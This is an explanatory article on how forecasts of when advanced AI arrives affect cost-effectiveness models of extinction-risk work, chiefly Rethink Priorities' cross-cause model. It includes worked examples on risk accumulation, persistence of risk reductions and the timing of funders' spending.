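# How AI timelines affect cost-effectiveness models of existential risk work

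## What a cross-cause cost-effectiveness model calculates

A cross-cause cost-effectiveness model estimates how much good a given sum of money does in different fields of charity and expresses every estimate in the same unit. The fields are usually global health, the welfare of farmed animals, and the prevention of catastrophes that could end humanity, such as engineered pandemics, nuclear war, and artificial intelligence (AI) that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Estimates for preventing catastrophes rest on guesses about the future, including one about when AI able to transform the world will arrive. Researchers call that guess an AI timeline, whether it is a single date or a probability distribution over dates.

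The best-known model of this kind is the cross-cause cost-effectiveness model (CCM), which the research organisation Rethink Priorities launched in November 2023. Users pick a project in a web browser, change any assumptions they think are wrong, and get a spread of possible results.

### One unit for bed nets, hens and extinction

A funder with a fixed budget has to choose among projects with very different effects. Handing out mosquito nets prevents deaths from malaria, a campaign against battery cages spares hens some suffering, and a biosecurity project may make a civilisation-ending pandemic slightly less likely, though nobody will ever observe whether it did. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* says that comparing such projects is pressing because money is limited. In *Introducing Rethink Priorities’ Cross-Cause Prioritization Series*, Marcus Davis writes that "Everyone is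 modeling, even if they think they aren't," and argues that funders who decline to calculate still make the comparison.

The CCM measures results in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) averted, or their equivalent, per $1,000 spent at the current margin, meaning the next $1,000 rather than the average of all spending so far. A DALY is a public health unit equal to the loss of one year of full health. Dying forty years early counts as forty DALYs, and living eight years with a condition that takes away a quarter of full health counts as two.

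The CCM arrives at this unit differently for each field. For health projects, it uses existing estimates, such as those from the charity evaluator GiveWell, and puts a distribution around each because the originals don't include uncertainty. For animals, it combines the size of a farmed population, the share a campaign will reach, the improvement in each animal's life and the cost. It then discounts the result for the chance that the species is not sentient and for its capacity for welfare relative to a human's. For work against extinction, it compares the years of human life lived with and without the project.

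The extinction estimate includes people born centuries from now, while the bed-net estimate leaves out any effects of a child's survival on later centuries. One commenter on the launch post thought this made comparison between the fields not very useful, since a longer view raises the extinction figure and leaves the health figure unchanged. Another was content to treat the long-run effect of health work as a small change in economic growth, probably negligible unless someone can name a mechanism. The first commenter is right that the two estimates cover different time spans, but whether this matters much depends on how health work affects later history and growth, which the CCM can't determine.

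### Who built it, and for what

Eight people built the CCM, including Derek Shiller, who also wrote the post announcing it, Marcus Davis, Laura Duffy and Michael Dickens, who worked on it under contract. It was released as part of a series of reports examining two ideas popular in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. The first is that funders should maximise expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The second is that anyone who does this will prioritise preventing existential catastrophe above everything else. The team said it wanted the tool to show how a choice of inputs leads to uncertainty about results. Rethink Priorities calls the tool inadequate for definitive comparisons, but planned to use it to assess its own research projects.

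The Rethink Priorities team has been just as blunt about the model's default inputs. It wanted them to reflect the best evidence and expert opinion, but its members could not agree on them, and it advised readers to put "very little trust in the default parameters". Where opinions differed, such as on how many years ahead to look, it chose something in the middle. One critic replied that the team underrates how many people will use the defaults unchanged, including some of the people it most wants to influence. The team accepted this as fair and suggested that users might one day be able to switch between several sets of defaults. The critic's worry seems well founded, because people faced with dozens of inputs are likely to leave most of them alone. A default result from the CCM therefore shows how the model behaves but is rather weak evidence about which charity is best.

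The CCM was still in use in early 2024, when Hayley Clatterbuck (2024) directed her audience to it in a conference talk, *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*. In May 2026 Rethink Priorities launched a newer cross-cause model, which divides the money in a pooled donation fund among other funds. According to its *Methodology*, the newer model first estimates effects in their native units, such as years of chicken suffering averted, then converts them under several competing sets of moral weights. It also has a separate multiplier for how AI may change each fund's effectiveness. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* describes the newer model as a "living tool" maintained by a team, but does not present it as the CCM's replacement. The CCM's current status is therefore uncertain, and it is safest to treat it as a tool of 2023 and 2024.

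### Sampling, failure and backfire

The chance of an engineered pandemic is not known precisely, so users of the CCM enter it as a probability distribution. They choose the distribution's shape and set its bounds and a confidence interval. The software then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, the standard method for a calculation with many uncertain inputs. At launch, it drew 150,000 independent samples from each distribution. Each simulated case uses one sample from every input, and the 150,000 cases together form the result.

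The CCM also accounts for the chance that a project fails even when every estimate about it is correct. If a campaign would avert 100 DALYs but has a 30% chance of failing, a simple model would record 70 DALYs in every case. The CCM draws the outcome at random, so about 70% of cases show 100 DALYs and the rest show zero. The average is 70 either way, but the CCM's results also show how often the campaign achieves nothing. That is useful to funders who dislike this risk, and the series that includes the CCM discusses such funders at length.

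A project meant to reduce extinction risk can also backfire and increase it. Clatterbuck describes a scenario from a separate report by Laura Duffy in which a project has a 20% chance of having any effect and, if it has one, a 55% chance that the effect is good. The project therefore has an 11% chance of a good effect, a 9% chance of a bad one and an 80% chance of none. If the good effect removes 10 basis points of extinction risk (a basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point) and the bad one adds 5, the expected reduction is 1.1 minus 0.45, or 0.65 basis points, compared with 10 if the good effect were certain. Clatterbuck reports that researchers surveyed in the field usually estimate that an effective project reduces the risk by between 0.1 and 10 basis points per billion dollars.

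Small probabilities like these are hard to estimate by sampling. In most simulated cases, humanity survives the coming decades with or without the project, or dies out despite it, so the project gets no credit. A project that removes one basis point of risk is decisive in about one case in 10,000, or 15 in 150,000. If it removes a hundredth of a basis point, most runs of the software will contain no decisive cases. A single decisive case can carry the value of thousands of years of civilisation, or of a settled galaxy. Rethink Priorities found that with a long future, the average swung between positive and negative from one run to the next and settled only after billions of samples. Soon after the launch, the team told users that an update would let them set the sample size.

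One reader asked why the team did not calculate the answer exactly. The reply was that simulation lets the designers change the model's structure later. Dickens added that he had also thought of calculating it exactly while working on the CCM, but the team had lacked the capacity. He said he had since written exact and numerical methods in his spare time but had not yet gotten the CCM to run on them.

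The CCM also draws each input independently of the others, a weakness that more samples would not fix. Rethink Priorities notes that if projects tend to backfire in the futures where humanity would have spread through space fastest, the expected value of the work could be massively negative. The arrival date of advanced AI is an obvious possible source of such correlations, since an early date could plausibly change the danger, the pace of settlement and the chance of success together.

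### Which risk, and over what period

Extinction risk is the chance that humanity dies out. Existential risk also includes the chance that humanity's long-term prospects are permanently destroyed in other ways, such as by a collapse without recovery. The CCM models extinction and catastrophes that kill many people but leave survivors. It does not model outcomes that are as bad as extinction but in which people survive.

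This omission matters most for AI. One commenter on the launch post put existential risk from all causes at perhaps 30%, but the chance that no one, AI included, is left to use the universe's resources at perhaps 0.1%. On that view, nearly all the risk lies in who ends up in control, and much of it could occur without human extinction. These are one person's guesses, but if they are right, counting only extinctions would miss some of the harm that AI safety work aims to prevent.

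The period also needs stating. A risk of 20% over a century is a cumulative risk; the matching annual risk is the constant yearly probability *r* for which

(1 − *r*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.8

and that gives *r* ≈ 0.223% a year. Dividing 20% by 100 gives 0.2%, which is slightly too low, because each year's risk applies only if humanity has survived the years before. (At 0.2% a year the century's total is about 18%.) Small annual figures build up. At 0.223% a year the chance of lasting a thousand years is 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times over, about 11%.

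### The sum underneath

Let *r*(*t*) be the annual risk in year *t* and *v*(*t*) the value of that year if humanity is alive to live it. The chance of surviving to the end of year *t* is

*S*(*t*) = (1 − *r*(1)) × (1 − *r*(2)) × … × (1 − *r*(*t*))

and the expected value of the future, up to a last year *H*, is

EV = *S*(1)*v*(1) + *S*(2)*v*(2) + … + *S*(*H*)*v*(*H*).

A project that lowers the risk in some years raises *S* in those years and in all later years. The project's value is the sum with the project minus the sum without it. Clatterbuck explains this step-by-step structure in her talk. The CCM estimates the same kind of quantity by simulation, using yearly risks that users can set for successive eras.

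A small example gives a shortcut. Suppose that humanity faces a 1% risk of extinction this year and none afterwards, that the count stops after 100 years, and that each year holds 8 billion healthy life-years. Surviving is worth 800 billion life-years, so the expected value is 0.99 × 800 billion, or 792 billion. A project costing $1 billion cuts this year's risk by one basis point, from 1% to 0.99%, and the expected value rises to 792.08 billion. The gain is 80 million life-years, or 80 DALY-equivalents per $1,000. Multiplying the risk removed by the value of surviving gives the same answer directly:

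0.0001 × 800 billion = 80 million.

Later dangers reduce the second factor, the value of surviving this year. If each of the other 99 years carries a 0.223% risk, that value falls from 800 billion to about 718 billion life-years, and the project's value falls to about 72 DALY-equivalents per $1,000. Clatterbuck credits the philosophers Toby Ord and David Thorstad with pointing out the odd consequence that preventing any one catastrophe can be less valuable in a more dangerous world, because others may follow.

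The shortcut is exact if a project changes the risk only in the first year, but approximate if the reduction is spread over many years. Removing a basis point of risk in year 50 protects fewer of the counted years than removing one now, and it protects them only if humanity survives until then.

### Size and order

The good a project does per dollar is roughly *R* × *V* / *C*, where *R* is the risk it removes, *V* is the value of surviving and *C* is the cost. *V* cancels in the ratio between two extinction projects' figures, provided that both projects act at about the same time. Inputs that affect only *V*, such as the last year counted, the value assigned to each future year and the risk that remains in later centuries, therefore change the size of every extinction estimate but not the order of the projects. The change in size can be enormous. Clatterbuck cites a factor of 110 million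 between two sets of assumptions in a report by her colleague Arvo Muñoz Morán on the value of reducing extinction risk.

The order of the projects depends on *R* and *C*. The CCM measures a project by the proportion of the yearly risk from a given source that it removes, so *R* depends on the initial size of that risk, the proportion removed, and the chances that the project fails or backfires. Doubling the assumed risk from pandemics doubles *R* for a pandemic project but doesn't change it for a nuclear one.

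*V* does not cancel in comparisons with bed nets or hens, because their estimates don't contain it. One commenter complained that the CCM would undervalue long-term work by a factor of more than 10²⁰ because its defaults leave out most of what a technologically mature civilisation could do. Including that factor would not change the order of pandemic, nuclear and AI projects if only extinction counted, but it would make any comparison with malaria nets absurdly lopsided. The team conceded that the model underestimates the expected value of the far future, and said users can raise the speed of settlement, the density of stars and the population around each star. Another commenter had found it hard to enter very large populations per star. The team replied that with large populations the expected return is enormous whatever the exact figure, and the choice depends on how a funder feels about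 the risk.

The size of *V* can change which of two extinction-risk projects ranks higher if one also prevents smaller catastrophes. Suppose projects A and B cost the same, and A reduces extinction risk by two basis points and B by one. If *V* is 800 billion life-years, A is worth 160 million life-years and B 80 million. If B also saves an expected 100 million life-years by preventing smaller catastrophes, it leads by 180 million to 160 million. If *V* is ten times larger, A leads by 1.6 billion to 900 million. The example is plausible, since the team says that under the CCM's defaults much of the value of work on natural disasters and biological risks comes from preventing smaller catastrophes.

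An AI timeline alters *R* for AI projects if it changes how much AI risk there is in the years when a project has its effect. It alters *V* for every project that aims to prevent extinction if it changes how dangerous or valuable the later years are.

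## How the arrival date of advanced AI is entered

An AI timeline can enter a cost-effectiveness model in four places. Yearly risk may be higher in the years when transformative AI is most likely to appear. The period of high risk may end when AI arrives, if AI that goes well makes humanity much safer. The value of each year may grow quickly from then on, because advanced AI might speed up the economy or allow very large populations of digital people. And a project may have to take effect before AI arrives, since safety research finished later could be useless.

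These four inputs should be consistent with each other. A user who expects transformative AI in 2032 might raise the risk for that year and change nothing else. The model would then describe a world in which AI arrives and raises risk for one year, but doesn't affect economic growth, any other risk or the usefulness of ten-year research programmes. Someone could believe that, but the user may not have intended to assume it.

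### Risks that accumulate and risks met once

The EA Forum wiki entry *State vs. step risk* describes a distinction that the philosopher Nick Bostrom appears to have originated. A state risk comes from being in a dangerous condition and builds up for as long as the condition lasts. For instance, if nobody deflects asteroids, one of a given size is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A transition risk (or step risk) comes from moving into a new condition, and its total does not generally depend on how long the move takes. This is a reason to reduce state risks as soon as possible, but it creates no general presumption for hurrying or delaying a transition. The entry cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020).

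AI is perhaps the clearest example of a transition risk. Nuclear war looks like a state risk, because the danger persists for as long as countries keep large arsenals ready to fire. Engineered pandemics are also mostly a state risk, though the yearly risk probably rises as the technology spreads. None of these risks fits its category perfectly. AI, for example, would also carry a state risk if someone could still build a dangerous system in any year after a safe first arrival.

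The EA Forum entry goes further and infers that most existential risk comes from transitions, since human-caused risks are much larger than natural ones. The risk of nuclear war is a reason to doubt this, because it is human-caused but accumulates year by year.

A transition risk can still go into a table of yearly figures. Let *p*(*t*) be the chance that humanity is alive and transformative AI arrives in year *t*, and let *q* be the chance that its arrival causes extinction. The annual risk from AI is then

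*p*(*t*) × *q* / *S*(*t* − 1)

where *S*(*t* − 1) is the chance of having survived until then. Suppose that *q* is 10% and that there are no other risks. If AI is certain to arrive in 2035, the annual risk is 10% in that year and zero in every other. If AI is equally likely to arrive in each of the next twenty years, the annual risk is 0.50% in the first year and creeps up to 0.55% in the last. The total is 10% in both cases.

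A state risk of 0.1% a year adds up to about 1% if AI arrives in ten years and about 5% if it arrives in fifty. An earlier arrival therefore reduces the state risk that humanity faces beforehand but does not change the transition risk, unless the date also changes *q*.

The arrival date probably changes *q*, since a later arrival leaves more time to prepare. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* adds the risk from deploying AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) to the background risk of extinction while humanity waits. In one example, the deployment risk falls by a tenth of its current level each year, and the background risk is 0.1% a year. Waiting another year is worth it as long as the fall in deployment risk is larger than the background risk, so humanity should wait until the deployment risk is down to about 1%. A government that fears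 for its own survival faces a higher background risk, so it would accept a higher deployment risk. If it puts its background risk at 1% a year, it would deploy AGI once the deployment risk fell to roughly 10%. This model treats the arrival date as a choice and calculates it, whereas a cross-cause model takes the date as given.

### The CCM's eras

The CCM lets users set a yearly risk for each of a series of eras, which can cover the coming millennia, but Rethink Priorities describes no input for the date of advanced AI. Users therefore have to express a timeline through the size of the risk in each era and the boundaries between eras. Someone who expects AI in the 2030s might enter a high AI risk for an early era and a low one afterwards.

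One commenter argued that a project could affect risk for a very long time, for example by helping to build an aligned superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people that pursues the goals its makers intended. The team replied that a user who expects one within 100 years could set the risks very low after the next century and treat the project as a small boost to its discovery. It added that users might think outcomes other than aligned superintelligence and extinction are possible, and that the CCM does not model trajectory changes, which affect how good the future is rather than whether there is one.

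This advice deals with the end of the high-risk period but does less for the other three inputs. A single yearly risk for the whole of the next century cannot reflect whether AI arrives in 2030 or 2090. Growth in value is also awkward to enter. By default, the CCM stops counting after a thousand years and limits the population to what Earth can support, and any growth beyond that comes from settling other star systems at a constant speed. This leaves no obvious way to represent an economic explosion in the 2030s.

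The CCM assumes that a project may change the risk for a few decades. If AI arrives in five years and the danger ends then, an AI safety project has only five years of AI risk to reduce. The user has to represent this by lowering the AI risk in later years.

The CCM can represent a single arrival date tolerably well, but only if the user translates that date into the model's inputs by hand. Uncertainty about the date is harder to represent. If a user is unsure whether advanced AI will arrive in 2030 or 2060, risk, safety and growth should all come early or all come late, but the CCM draws its inputs independently and so cannot link them.

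### Years in place of centuries

The economists and philosophers who first worked on the value of reducing extinction risk measured time in centuries, but Arvo Muñoz Morán's model, which is separate from the CCM, uses years. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* gives near-term AI timelines as one reason for the change, because the earlier models could not handle periods shorter than a century.

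Changing the unit from centuries to years also requires adjusting how value grows. Under the cubic path, one of his assumptions about growth, the second century is 8 times as valuable as the first and the third is 27 times as valuable. Applied to years, the same rule would make 2028 worth 27 times as much as 2026. Muñoz Morán therefore replaces the number of the century with 0.01*y* + 0.99, where *y* is the number of the year. In year 51 this equals 1.5, so the cubic path gives 1.5³, or about 3.4 times today's value.

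His logistic path is the one closest to an AI timeline. Value rises slowly, then explosively, then levels off at a cap. He writes the curve in two ways, one of which is

*v*(*t*) = *c* × (1 − e^(−(*t*/*a*)^*b*)) + 1

with today's yearly value set to 1. Here *c* sets the cap, *a* is the number of years until value reaches about two thirds of it, and a higher *b* means a longer delay before the rise. He notes that *a* = 500 and *b* = 2 give a few decades before an explosion, "perhaps because of transformative AI". With those settings value reaches about 1% of the cap after 50 years and 4% after 100. If the cap is 125 million times today's value, as in one of his illustrations, even 1% of it is an enormous jump, and the growth starts at once. The curve has no single year in which AI arrives, so a user with a date in mind must decide which point on the slope it corresponds to.

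Muñoz Morán also lets users set the length of each high-risk and low-risk era, so they can directly specify when the danger ends. He doesn't model preparation time, so a project takes effect immediately. His equations can include a delay, since they accept any new sequence of yearly risks. In his example, the yearly risks are 50%, 50%, 20%, 40% and 10%, and a project that halves the risk for three years changes them to 25%, 25%, 10%, 40% and 10%. With two years of preparation, they would be 50%, 50%, 10%, 20% and 5%. If AI arrived in the second year, the delayed project would not have reduced the risk from it.

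### Races between outcomes

A common way to estimate AI risk is to multiply the probabilities of a chain of events, such as that people build advanced AI, that it seeks power and that nobody can stop it. This method leaves out the order and timing of other events. One entrant in an essay contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy rebuilt such a chain as a race between three outcomes: a catastrophe from AI that escapes control, an unrelated catastrophe, and a solution to AI alignment. He gave each step a duration as well as a probability, taking the durations from his own 2022 survey of people concerned with AI risk. He then simulated the race thousands of times and counted how often each outcome came first.

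The chance of catastrophe from uncontrolled AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7% because about a fifth of the survey answers put the solution to alignment before the catastrophe, and the race counts those answers. Comparing only the medians would miss them, because the median date for solving alignment (2060) was slightly later than the median date for an AI catastrophe (between 2054 and 2057).

The 6.7% figure deserves less confidence than the mechanism behind it, because the entrant conceded that some survey questions were ambiguous and treated alignment as a single discovery that removes the risk completely. A higher risk of other catastrophes, which had more time to happen first, also offset some of the reduction in AI risk.

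Continuous-time Markov chains, which actuaries use to model illness and death, represent the same competition with equations. The modeller lists the states humanity can be in, some of them permanent, and gives each possible move between them a rate, which can vary over time. The modeller could enter a timeline as the rate of moving from a world without transformative AI to a world with it.

One published demonstration skips that step and lets the AI risk itself grow exponentially, based on Ord's estimate of 10% over a century. It states a doubling time of five years, but its starting rate reproduces Ord's 10% only if the risk doubles every ten years. With a ten-year doubling time, about 0.3% of the century's AI risk falls in the first twenty years and half falls in the last ten. The growth rate was only meant as an illustration, but it implies a very long AI timeline, which a reader could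 not infer from the 10% alone.

### When to spend the money

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models how much of its money a funder should spend each year if it wants AGI to go well. It does not compare AI work with bed nets, but it treats the arrival date more explicitly than any other model described here.

The funder can buy research or influence over AI developers. Together these make up its preparedness, and the chance of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. The funder maximises

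*U* = ∫ *Q*(*t*) × *p*(*t*) × e^(−*dt*) d*t*

where *Q*(*t*) is the chance of success if AGI arrives at time *t*, *p*(*t*) is now the probability density of arrival at that time, and *d* is a discount rate. The model works out the chance of success for every possible date and weights it by how likely the date is. Preparation time matters because the funder must build up its research and influence before AGI arrives. Both also decay, and influence loses half its value in about 2.8 years under the default settings.

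Users enter their timeline as two points, such as a 25% chance by one year and a 50% chance by another. The software fits a log-normal distribution through them, a curve with a long tail of late dates. Cook and Corlouer warn that the choice of points matters. In October 2022, the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 75% by 2072. Counting from 2022, the first two dates are 8 and 18 years away, so the second wait is 2.25 times the first. In a log-normal distribution, the wait until the 75% date is longer than the wait until the 50% date by the same factor, which puts the 75% date at about 2062 instead of 2072. If the user enters the 2030 and 2072 points instead, the median moves from 2040 to 2042.

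The discount rate covers other disasters that would make the AI work pointless, including some that fall short of extinction. Cook and Corlouer set it at 2% a year, so success in 2100 counts for 21% as much as success in 2022. Across their range of 0.5% to 5%, that figure falls from 68% to 2%. A commenter on the forum version of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* thought 2% far too high for risks other than AI. It is surely far too high as an extinction rate, because it implies about an 86% chance of disaster within a century. It is easier to defend as a rate for everything that might make the funder's work irrelevant, including other people solving the problem first.

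With a median arrival date of 2030, the best plan in their model is to spend roughly 25% to 35% of the funder's money each year up to 2030, depending on how hard the problem is. With a median of 2040 and medium difficulty, the figure is about 12%. These results rest on rough inputs from October 2022. Cook supplied the estimates and says he spent at least five minutes on each, "sometimes no more". The pool of money included Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune, then put at $17 billion, which was lost the following month.

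Cook and Corlouer also assume that spending cannot change when AGI arrives, so their model leaves out any benefit from policies that slow AI down. They consider their model's weak treatment of research by outsiders a bigger problem, especially for people with long timelines.

*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* models the same decision, but its donors choose a spending rate only once per decade and ignore everything after two centuries, because the software could not have handled yearly choices. The model is of little use to a funder who expects AGI within ten years, since everything that matters to that funder happens within one ten-year step.

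### Dates a user could enter now

Forecasts have changed considerably since those models appeared. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions gave August 2028 for "weakly general AI" (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the "first general AI system" (about 1,900). A modeller might use the date for the weaker system as the start of AI risk and the date for the stronger one as the start of rapid growth, but neither question is about when AI will transform the world.

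*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports a median arrival date for AGI of 2050 from its expert panel and 2047 from forecasters with strong track records. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the panel gave a median chance of 80%. A user who enters 2050 as an unconditional median therefore overstates the panel's confidence, because its answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%). The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

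Some forecasters start from a rate of progress. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, AI Futures group, April 2026) estimates that the length of task AI can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. To get a date from this rate, a user must choose the task length that counts as transformative. If the trend holds, each doubling of that threshold makes the date about four months later, so even a large disagreement about the threshold shifts the date by a few years at most.

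A model that uses a forecast's whole distribution will usually give a different answer from one that uses only the median. Suppose that AI is equally likely to arrive in 2029, 2033 or 2060, so the median is 2033. A safety project that starts in 2026 and needs five years to produce anything useful will be ready in 2031. A model that uses only the median gives it full credit, although it is in time for only two of the three dates. A project that needs ten years gets no credit in that model, although it is in time if AI arrives in 2060.

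The estimate of state risk changes as well. At 0.1% a year from 2026, the total risk before the median date is about 0.7%. Averaging over the three dates doubles it to about 1.4%, most of which comes from the 2060 date.

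## How long a risk reduction lasts

Once a project takes effect, its value depends on how many years it keeps risk below what it would have been without the project. Muñoz Morán calls this number of years persistence. In his earlier example, a project halves the risk for three years, so its persistence is three years.

In the fourth year of that example, the risk is back at 40%, but the earlier cut has raised the chance that anyone is alive to face it from 20% to about 51%. A short-lived cut in risk can therefore have very long-lived consequences. When arguing about whether a project's effects fade, it is easy to confuse how long the cut lasts with how long its consequences last.

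Toby Ord's original model of the value of reducing extinction risk assumed that a reduction lasts one century. David Thorstad kept that assumption and briefly considered one alternative, a permanent reduction. Muñoz Morán lets the reduction last for any length of time from one year to forever.

### Twenty scenarios, five durations

His model combines four risk profiles with five value trajectories, which are assumptions about how much each future year is worth, to make twenty scenarios. The risk can stay constant, fall exponentially towards a floor, be high for one period and low afterwards, or be high for two periods with a calm stretch between them. For each scenario he calculates the value of a project with a persistence of 1, 5, 50, 500 or 2,000 years.

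The project in these calculations cuts each year's extinction risk by one ten-thousandth of its existing level, a relative reduction of one basis point. This is much smaller than an absolute reduction of one basis point. At an annual risk of 0.2229%, a relative cut of this size lasting fifty years lowers the total chance of extinction by about a tenth of a basis point, the bottom of the range that Clatterbuck reported for an effective project costing a billion dollars.

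With every future year worth the same as a present one, Muñoz Morán gets these results, in years of present-day value:

| Risk profile | 1 year | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years | 2,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 0.00010 | 0.00050 | 0.00474 | 0.0302 | 0.0443 |
| One risk period, then low risk | 0.00177 | 0.00887 | 0.0884 | 0.207 | 0.312 |
| Two risk periods | 0.00146 | 0.00728 | 0.0725 | 0.170 | 0.382 |
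| Exponentially falling risk | 0.00011 | 0.00052 | 0.00497 | 0.0319 | 0.0485 |

A year of present-day value means roughly 8 billion people living at 85% of full health, or 6.8 billion healthy life-years. If the project cost $1 billion, the values in the row for one risk period would be about 12 healthy life-years per $1,000 with a persistence of one year, 600 with fifty years and 2,100 with two thousand years.

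Extending the risk reduction from one year to 50 multiplies the value in that row by 50, but extending it from 50 years to 500 multiplies the value by only 2.3. The gains slow in the same way when value grows over time, though all five figures are then far larger.

### Why the gain flattens

Muñoz Morán explains that returns diminish because a cut in risk two centuries from now helps only if humanity survives until then. The later years of a risk reduction are therefore worth less than the early ones.

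With constant risk and constant value, this is the whole explanation, and the sum is short. Call the annual risk *r* and the share of it that the project removes *f*. The cut in year *t* matters only if humanity reaches that year, which has probability (1 − *r*)^(*t* − 1). It then removes *f* × *r* of risk, and surviving the year is worth 1/*r* years on average. Multiplying the three gives *f* × (1 − *r*)^(*t* − 1), and adding up the years from 1 to the persistence *P* gives

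gain ≈ (*f*/*r*) × (1 − (1 − *r*)^*P*).

The bracket on the right is the chance of extinction within *P* years. A risk reduction that lasts *P* years therefore has that fraction of the value of a permanent one. If the extinction risk is 0.2229% a year, a reduction must last about 310 years to have half the value of a permanent one. A reduction that lasts 2,000 years has nearly 99% of that value, so making it permanent would add almost nothing.

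Survival odds explain much less of the bend in the row for one risk period. The annual risks in Muñoz Morán's worked example, 0.2229% for a hundred years and 0.01% after that, reproduce the row to within about 2%. With those risks, surviving is worth about 8,100 years of present-day value, nearly all of it after the first century, so the hundredth year of persistence is worth only about 1% less than the first. Each year adds roughly the same amount, 0.0018, so the gain rises in an almost straight line.

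After the risk period ends, the project still removes the same fraction of the risk, but the risk is 22 times lower, so each further year of persistence adds only about 0.00008. The first hundred years contribute about 0.18 and the next four hundred about 0.03. Muñoz Morán's general advice that extra persistence is most valuable for projects with little of it also holds for this profile, but the returns drop suddenly after a century instead of tapering off.

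The row for two risk periods supports this reading. If the risk reduction lasts 500 years, the figure is lower than for one risk period, because a world with more danger ahead is worth less. The figure is higher than for one period if the reduction lasts 2,000 years, because the project is still reducing risk when the danger returns.

All of this depends on measuring a project by the proportion of risk it removes. Muñoz Morán keeps that assumption from the earlier models because it builds in diminishing returns, which he finds realistic. But it suits some projects badly, including one of his examples of long persistence, a shield in space that protects Earth from asteroids for thousands of years. Asteroids will not become rarer when the risk from AI or engineered pandemics falls, so the shield would remove about the same absolute risk every year, and its value would keep rising well past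 the first century.

### Fifty years as a ceiling

Muñoz Morán hypothesizes that a risk reduction is unlikely to last more than fifty years. He thinks few projects reduce risk both by a lot and for a long time, though some may do one or the other. He also expects political and technological change to weaken a project's effects, and thinks somebody else would probably have done something similar eventually.

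That last reason is the trickiest to put into numbers. He describes a project that lowers risk for ten years from year 1, when another actor would have done the same thing in year 5, and leaves open how to count it. The answer depends on what the other actor does instead:

- If the other actor drops the plan, risk is lower in years 1 to 4 but higher in years 11 to 14. With a steady risk the two nearly cancel.
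- If the other actor waits until year 11 and acts then, the project has added about ten years of protection.
- If the danger peaks in year 12, say because advanced AI arrives, and the other actor has dropped the plan, the project has done harm.

The fifty-year ceiling is a judgement, and he offers no data on how long past projects kept risks down. The ceiling matters less than it might seem, because in the row for one risk period, a fifty-year project already achieves 28% of what a 2,000-year project does. Most real policies probably last between five and fifty years, and a fifty-year project is worth about ten times as much as a five-year one. Duration and strength are interchangeable in that range, so removing ten basis points of the existing risk for five years is worth almost exactly as much as removing one for fifty.

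Rethink Priorities concludes that a risk reduction must last a relatively long time to have great value, which may be implausible. This conclusion fits the results that assume constant value better than it fits the other results. If value grows with the cube of time and a low-risk era follows the risk period, a risk reduction that lasts one year is worth about 10,900 years of present-day value.

The CCM assumes that a project may change the risk for a few decades, which is close to the fifty-year hypothesis. Rethink Priorities rules out any perpetual effect, so a project's main value in the CCM is helping humanity get through those decades. "A few decades" could mean twenty years or forty, and as long as the risk stays high, a project that works for forty years is worth about twice as much as one that works for twenty.

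The CCM's animal welfare estimates also need a duration, and one of its designers said he thought of it as the time until the same policies would have been adopted anyway. Users could treat extinction projects the same way. A biosecurity rule that governments would otherwise have introduced fifteen years later would then have a persistence of about fifteen years, even if it stayed in force for a century.

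### Effects that fade

Most effects probably weaken gradually, so a model in which they last a fixed number of years and then stop is crude. Murphy (2024), in *Sensitive assumptions in longtermist modeling*, starts from a model in which a project lowers the risk equally in every century, then shrinks the effect by a constant fraction each century. Shrinking it by just 1% per century reduces the project's value by 80% to 97%, depending on the initial risk and how much of it the project removes.

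A risk reduction can lose most of its value even if it fades slowly. Suppose the risk is 0.2% per century and a project halves it permanently. Humanity's expected future then grows from about 500 centuries to about 1,000. If the reduction instead shrinks by 1% per century, the total risk it removes is limited to about ten percentage points, and the gain falls from 500 centuries to about 44. The loss is so large because nearly all the value of the permanent reduction came from protecting people tens of thousands of years from now.

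Murphy expects real decay to be much faster than this. An effect can last for centuries only with extraordinary coordination between generations or with lock-in, an arrangement that later people cannot easily undo. Future dangers will also probably differ from present ones, so a measure against today's dangers will cover a shrinking share of the total.

Both reasons are convincing, but they are objections to models that assume permanent effects. The CCM already counts no benefits beyond the first few decades, and a decay of 1% per century is negligible over fifty years. Murphy also acknowledges that the problem largely disappears if most of the risk falls in the near future, before the effect has time to fade.

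The forum post *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* makes a more radical claim. Its author observes that where people can measure a project's effects accurately, as in global health, those effects decay to zero within years or decades. He expects the same pattern, which Thorstad calls rapid diminution, for projects against extinction: the range of possible futures with the project should soon look just like the range without it. He is therefore glad that the CCM counts nothing after the year 3023.

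That cut-off is weak support for him because it is only a default setting in the CCM, not an estimate that effects have faded by then. The comparison with global health is doubtful too. A village that receives bed nets may come to resemble one that didn't, because growth and later health programmes reach both. After human extinction, the world would not catch up in this way unless other intelligent life took humanity's place. One critic of the argument added that people are bad at measuring long-term effects, so the lack of measured examples is weak evidence that such effects don't exist.

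Rethink Priorities' newer model lets users apply this kind of scepticism. Each worldview (a set of moral and factual assumptions) includes a "wash-out" factor between 0 and 1 for each of six periods: 0–4 years, 5–9, 10–19, 20–99, 100–499, and 500 or more. The factor covers both effects that fade and a future that turns out smaller than expected. Unlike persistence, it is a discount on benefits. If a user sets it to zero after a century, the model counts no benefit from averting extinction for anyone who lives later than that, even if the project reduced the risk for only a year.

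### Could a project lower risk for good?

The main objection to capping persistence is that a project that helps to build aligned superintelligence might permanently lower every later risk. The CCM team advised setting later risks very low and treating the project as a small boost.

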